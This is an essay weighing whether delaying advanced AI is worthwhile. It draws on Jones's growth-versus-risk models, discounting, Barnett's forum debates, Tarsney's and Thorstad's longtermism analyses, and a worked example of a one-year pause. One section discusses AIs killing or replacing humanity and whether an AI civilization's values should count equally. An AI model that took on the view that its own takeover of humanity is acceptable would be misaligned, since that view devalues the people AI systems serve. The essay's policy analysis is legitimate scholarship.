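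Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticises the paper for never mentioning consent. A delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including those who would die waiting. Commenters disagreed about whether a government that delayed AI would harm these people or merely fail to help them. One side compared the delay to forcibly stopping a surgeon from saving a patient. The other blamed the disease and said nobody has a right to treatments that scientists have not yet discovered. If failing to help is less serious than harming, a death during the delay should count for less than a death caused by a launch, and the best delay would be longer than in Bostrom's tables.

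### How much risk greater wealth would justify

Jones asks a similar question about income, and finds that the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In his simple model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year that people use it. They should stop using it when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the risk. He estimates that the ratio is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

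That value rises as people get richer, and it rises faster if γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is higher. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people are. They should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, wellbeing can never rise above a fixed ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not use AI at all at either value of γ.

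In a second model, people face the whole risk at once and must decide whether to use AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking, both when the death rate stays the same and when it halves, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
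| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, whereas longer lives justify a risk of more than a quarter. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how long people live, while extra consumption adds less and less to well-being. We can roughly check the figure for longer lives. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year on top of a 1 per cent death rate, so a life counts for 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years, and a 25 per cent risk of extinction would bring it back to 50.

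Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With unlimited consumption and γ = 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because many later generations also live longer.

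That last figure is a poor argument against a short delay. Jones compares using AI with never using it, so in his comparison not using it denies longer lives to every later generation. A one-year delay would deny them only to the people who died during that year. Jones also says that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include such waiting, and the corrected code that Houlden released in August 2025 produces cases in which some pause is best.

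### Impatience

Pure time preference can make a delay matter much more, even if we count every future generation. For the million-year civilization that climbs from 1 to 10 units of value a year, a one-year delay with a fixed end time loses slightly less than one part in a million of the total. If we discount by 1 per cent a year, the whole future is worth about 190 units and the delay loses 0.9 of them, or about half of 1 per cent. The increase in the chance of survival needed to make up for the delay is then roughly 5,000 times as large as it is without discounting.

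Discounting can turn a gain from delay into a loss. With a progress-driven end time, a one-year delay raised the four-year toy civilization's total from 10 units to 11. If each year counts for 20 per cent less than the one before, the same delay lowers the total from about 6.6 to 6.3.

Ord objects to basing the argument for progress on impatience. In a case like this one, impatience is the only reason to count faster progress as an improvement, and few supporters of progress would say they value it for that reason.

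Impatience is also an unreliable reason to hurry. Bostrom points out that many people discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Such people might set a launch date, decide when it arrives that they would rather not take the risk that day, and do the same every time they reschedule.

Ord's objection does not apply to someone who will die during the delay. A patient with a year to live may care as much about distant years as near ones and still need the cure now, because a later one would be no use to her. Bostrom's models count the chance of dying before launch as a death rate and use the discount rate only for impatience, so people still die while they wait even when the discount rate is zero.

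## Weighing a likely loss against an uncertain change of direction

If a delay to AI postpones a cure, we can estimate roughly how many patients will die waiting for it, but nobody can test a forecast of how the same delay would affect civilization in a thousand years. Matthew Barnett, who thinks advanced AI is inevitable, concludes that the nearer and more predictable effects should usually guide our decisions.

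### The exchange under Barnett's post

In February 2024, Matthew Barnett asked in his forum thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, why so few effective altruists had explored the case for speeding AI up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied the same day that, on a purely longtermist view, accelerating AI by a year adds only about one part in 10 billion to the resources civilization can reach. He concluded that the decision depends on indirect effects, meaning all the effects of changing the date other than bringing the future closer. He thought these could favor either choice, but that delay looked better.

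A commenter called Pablo argued that how a technology like AI unfolds matters far more than when it does. He thought the generation that first builds human-level AI would have much more influence over how many sentient AIs exist in a trillion years than the millionth generation would.

Barnett replied that nobody had shown that our actions have predictable effects over such periods. He also objected to comparing the short-term effect of accelerating AI with the long-term effect of safety research, because acceleration might also have long-term effects, such as making very large populations more likely. On 5 February he called the long-term effects of both "very speculative" and said it was generally better to do what is best in the short term, while keeping the long term in mind.

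Greenblatt had already denied making that comparison. He had claimed only that the direct effect is tiny by longtermist standards and that longtermists therefore have to look at the indirect effects. He agreed with Barnett that nobody in the thread had compared the long-term effects in detail.

Both men can be right, because the indirect effects could be far larger than the direct one and still be very hard to predict. If we could predict nothing about them, even a longtermist would have to decide by the direct effect, however small. But knowing a little about the indirect effects may be enough to decide by them instead.

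In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) points out that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data, so he doesn't find claims about billions of years credible. He would still accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one.

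Counting only the lives of people alive now, one percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.8 points. In Barnett's two examples, each year of delay cuts the risk by 10 points and 0.1 points, so the first clearly favors delay and the second clearly doesn't. He opposes delay because he thinks the risk is very low and that waiting would hardly reduce it.

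The benefits are uncertain too. Charlie_Guthmann, a commenter on the 2026 post, told Barnett that he could not claim ignorance about the harms while taking the benefits for granted. He noted that a new drug takes at least about seven years to win approval, so AI that could invent drugs in 2030 might not change treatment much until the early 2040s. Delay would still do harm, because if a cure always comes twelve years after AI, delaying AI by a year also delays the cure by a year. But the loss would be smaller if something other than AI, such as a shortage of laboratories, was holding the cure back.

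### If AI replaced us

Barnett also disputes how much would be lost if AIs killed everyone. An asteroid that did so might leave no intelligent life on Earth, whereas the AIs could build their own civilization and spread through space. He would regard human extinction caused by AIs as an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but not as the loss of the whole future. He thinks such AIs would probably be conscious, and sees no impartial reason to prefer human values to theirs.

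A commenter called Denkenberger replied that this works only if the AIs' future would be worth the same as ours to within one part in a billion. Otherwise the difference, added up over the whole future, would be enormous. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone humans' loss of control. Denkenberger thought we would probably lose control eventually, but that the stakes would still be astronomical if we had even a tiny chance of keeping it.

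The longer the future, the smaller the chance can be. If humans who kept control now had a 1 per cent chance of keeping it for a million years, preventing a takeover would gain 10,000 expected years of human control. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected gain would be about nine hours. Denkenberger's reply would then work only if the future were far larger than a million years of human control, such as a civilization spread across billions of galaxies.

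Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, pointed out that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AIs could keep running without humans. Power stations would soon fail, and no AI civilization would follow.

### How long a difference lasts

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has tried to measure how much our ignorance of the far future weakens longtermism. A 2020 draft, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives several reasons for pessimism about predicting that future. Experts often forecast politics and economics badly, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. Small differences in a complex system can grow until prediction becomes impossible. It is hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their choices even a few centuries later. He adds that nobody has a collection of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead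 that we could use to measure our accuracy.

In the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Tarsney models how later events can erase the difference an action makes. Suppose an action makes some good state of the world more likely. Later events may destroy that state where it exists, or bring it about where it was missing. After either kind of event, it no longer matters what the original action achieved.

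If these events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). Adding this up over all future years gives an expected duration of about 1/r. A rate of 1 per cent a year gives 100 years, and a rate of 0.01 per cent gives 10,000.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a public health programme that gains 10,000 years of healthy life with spending it to slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that everyone on Earth, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise this chance by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, it raises the chance of survival by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He chose this figure to be unfavourable to longtermism.

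If civilization stays on Earth and produces value at a constant rate v, the expected value of the second grant is about

p × v ÷ r,

as long as 1/r is much shorter than the time for which Earth stays habitable. In a second version, people begin to settle other stars after a thousand years and spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. The table gives the value of the survival grant as a multiple of the value of the health programme.

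| Yearly rate r | Expected duration of the difference | Civilization stays on Earth | Civilization spreads through space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

The survival grant does more good if r is below about 0.0135 per cent a year in the version with space settlement, or about one in 80 million a year in the version without it. The threshold without space settlement is extremely demanding, and Tarsney thinks it is plausible but far from obvious that r is below the threshold with space settlement.

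Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about r. He thinks we should give at least a 1-in-1,000 chance to space settlement and, if it happens, at least a 1-in-1,000 chance to a rate of 0.0001 per cent or lower. Together those chances are one in a million, and one-millionth of 47 million is 47, so the survival grant is still 47 times as valuable. But nearly all of that value depends on an unlikely case. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if we are willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and that otherwise it may not.

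Tarsney leaves speed-ups out of this model because they do not move civilization into a lasting state it would otherwise have missed. If we apply the model to delaying AI, it covers only any change of direction, so we have to add the effect of postponement separately.

If a year of good governance is worth as much as a year of AI's benefits, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of good governance outweighs one lost year of benefits only if the difference lasts more than 100 years, so r must be below 1 per cent a year. This condition is much easier to meet than Tarsney's thresholds, because governments acting together could change the odds far more than a $1 million grant. The worry about tiny probabilities is also weaker here, unless even a one-point gain is unrealistic.

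Lock-in would lower r by making institutions harder to overturn. If humans will lose control anyway, as Barnett claims, r is higher, at least for any benefit that depends on humans staying in control.

When we are unsure about r, we should average the expected durations, not the rates. If there is a 90 per cent chance that r is 10 per cent a year and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.01 per cent, the expected duration is about 1,009 years. Using the average rate, about 9 per cent, would wrongly give about 11 years.

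Unpredictability should count against the trajectory argument, and the calculation already includes it through the small change in probability and the limited duration. Lowering the result again just because the far future is hard to predict counts the same uncertainty twice. A further reduction would need another reason, such as evidence that people who make these estimates tend to exaggerate them.

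### Thorstad's objection

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists overstate the value of reducing risk now because they overlook the risks that remain. Preventing a catastrophe this century secures a long future only if humanity also survives the centuries that follow.

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. At 1 per cent it can expect 99. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds an expected 0.01 centuries divided by the risk per century, which is five years if that risk is 20 per cent. In a million-year future, the same cut would add 10,000 years. So someone who thinks the risk is high in every century has less reason to reduce it now than someone who thinks it is low, contrary to the usual argument that high risk makes the work urgent.

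Thorstad applies this to a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risks by 1 per cent. One estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life gained. Allowing for a 20 per cent risk per century from all sources raises that cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme cuts biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

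Thorstad also thinks longtermists expect too many future people. If birth rates settle at the low levels that many demographers predict, fewer than about 30 billion more people may ever be born. He thinks that even in Tarsney's version with space settlement, colonists would stay on each new planet for about a thousand years before they had much reason to move on. With expansion that slow, the threshold for r falls to roughly a tenth of Tarsney's figure. He does not model digital minds, which could make the population of an AI civilization far larger.

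Thorstad's point about continuing risk greatly reduces the possible gain from delaying AI, but a delay could still be worthwhile. If the continuing risk is 20 per cent a century, a one-year delay that cuts risk by one percentage point still gains five years for the one it loses. A cut of 0.2 points would be enough to break even.

The usual reply is what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. If it fell to 0.01 per cent per century from the next century on, humanity could expect about a million more years, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would again be worth about 10,000 years. Even a 10 per cent chance of such a fall would make the cut worth about 1,000 years.

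Advanced AI might cause the fall in risk by helping people detect new diseases or by making society rich enough to be more willing to pay for safety. Tarsney finds the hypothesis plausible but highly speculative. He points out that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks that worry us today, so new technology may keep creating new ones.

Supporters of a delay who rely on this reply must also accept that, if AI will end the dangerous period, delaying AI prolongs it. To break even, the delay has to make the transition safer by about as much as it adds in state risk. If state risk is 20 per cent a century and comes entirely from dangers that AI would remove, a one-year delay has to lower the risk of the transition by about 0.22 percentage points.

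### When we don't know which way the effect goes

So far we have assumed that the delay helps. Suppose instead that it has a probability q of raising the chance of a good future by one percentage point, and otherwise lowers that chance by one point. If q is 50 per cent, the two possible changes cancel out on average, leaving only the loss of a year. We can treat most accidental effects of a delay, such as which children are born, in the same way.

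Often, though, we have some evidence about the direction. The next table shows how likely the delay must be to help for it to be worth losing one year, if we again value a year of good governance and a year of AI's benefits equally.

| Yearly rate r | Expected duration | Probability of helping must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 100% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 55% |
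| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 50.5% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 50.005% |

If a change of direction lasts for a million years, the calculation favours a delay that is even a few thousandths of a percentage point more likely to help than to harm. That difference is far too small for anyone to detect by thinking about geopolitics. An equally small difference the other way would count against the delay, so the verdict could change whenever we read a new argument.

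Some philosophers think we should not settle on one probability in such cases. A pause might allow more time for safety research but also give more power to whoever enforces it, and we may have no way to weigh these effects precisely. Suppose r is 0.1 per cent and we can say only that the probability of helping is between 45 and 60 per cent. The change of direction is then worth anything from a loss of one year to a gain of two. Subtracting the lost year gives a range from a loss of two years to a gain of one.

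This is a problem for Barnett as well as his opponents. He wants near-term benefits to decide the matter when the long-term effects are too speculative. But if the long-term effects have no single expected value, adding a definite near-term benefit doesn't give the total one either. He needs a separate principle that lets us set aside effects we can't estimate. Many people accept such a principle in ordinary life. G. E. Moore, whom Tarsney quotes, wrote in 1903 that nobody rationally bases their choices on forecasts reaching beyond a few centuries. Tarsney assumes precise probabilities, so his results don't cover cases where we lack them.

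### Waiting in order to learn

We may also be able to predict that waiting will help even if we don't know what we will learn. In the 2024 thread, the commenter emre kaplan argued that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible, but that we can still learn about AI before we build the most powerful systems. He thought a 2 per cent better chance of reaching utopia instead of mediocrity was worth far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner.

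Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the leading safety method has a fatal flaw, and a year's research has a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If developers would then fix it, waiting a year has a 2 per cent chance of preventing disaster. Looking for the flaw therefore helps even when we don't know whether it exists. But the gain disappears if nobody looks, or if developers go ahead whatever the researchers find. Researchers may also learn things that make AI more dangerous in the wrong hands.

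Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have supported delaying the industrial revolution. Another commenter, Michael_PJ, doubted that anyone at the time could have used what they learned from a delay, but thought delaying might have been right if they could have. He added that a good outcome does not show that caution would have been a mistake at the time.

Barnett's better objection is that we learn to make a technology safe mostly by using it. He argues in the 2026 post that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. If AI is similar, stopping it would also stop the learning. This counts heavily against withdrawing existing models, but much less against a pause in training more powerful ones, because people could still find faults in the current models by using them. The argument also assumes that people survive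 to learn from the mistakes, as engineers do when they study a crashed aircraft to improve the next one. If an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to do this.

### What the comparison leaves out

All these calculations add up good and bad outcomes. They leave out moral considerations unrelated to value, such as rights, as Ord says of his own framework. Barnett objects that slowing AI usually requires governments to coerce people and restrict their freedom to experiment, and he prefers a presumption of liberty. His opponents can answer that developers who risk everyone's lives also restrict other people's freedom, since nobody else has consented to the risk.

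We can include some of these considerations by giving certain deaths more weight. If a death that developers cause counts ten times as much as a death from a disease they might have cured, the one-year delay breaks even at 0.08 percentage points of extinction risk instead of 0.8. But someone will reject any weighting if they think it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, whatever the benefits, or that governments may never forbid peaceful research.

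### Questions to ask about a particular delay

Suppose every leading developer in the United States and China stops training more powerful models for one year. Inspectors visit the data centres, existing models stay in use, and the agreement lapses unless governments renew it. The figures below are invented to show how the questions fit together and why it helps to ask them in this order.

1. How much later will advanced AI arrive? Chips pile up during the pause, and developers use them to make up three months. The real delay is nine months.

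2. What do people lose in that time? They lose nine months of AI's benefits. About 46 million people would normally die in nine months, so if AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the pause costs about 4.6 million lives.

3. Does the pause make a good future more likely? Safety research adds 1 percentage point. Nuclear war and other dangers during the wait subtract 0.1, the new power of the inspectors and their governments subtracts 0.3, and the chance that the pause never ends subtracts 0.1. The net gain is 0.5 points.

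4. Could people get the same gain without stopping? If developers could have done half of that safety research while training continued, the pause itself adds only 0.5 points, which the harms cancel. The lost nine months would then decide against it. Assume here that the full point really does depend on stopping.

5. How long will the difference last? A gain of 0.5 points outweighs nine months if the difference lasts more than 150 years on average, which means that r must be below about 0.67 per cent a year.

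6. How sure are we that the pause helps? The harms come to 0.5 points, so if safety research adds less than that, the pause makes the future worse, and the damage grows the longer the difference lasts. Someone who can say only that the research would add between 0.3 and 1.5 points has no clear verdict yet. They would learn more from studying what researchers achieve in a year than from refining their estimate of the next million years.

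7. Is the pause good for people alive now? Their chance of survival rises by 0.9 points, the gain from safety research minus the added danger of waiting. That is 72 million expected lives, more than the 46 million people who would die even if AI could have saved all of them. On these figures, the pause is worthwhile even for someone who ignores later generations. If safety research added only 0.3 points, it would save 16 million expected lives, and the pause would be worthwhile only if AI would have prevented fewer than about a third of the deaths.

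8. Does anyone have a right that settles the matter? The pause forbids some research and makes some patients wait, while going ahead exposes everyone to a risk that most of them have had no say in. An agreement between governments gives at least some of those people a say, though citizens who cannot vote their government out have much less of one.
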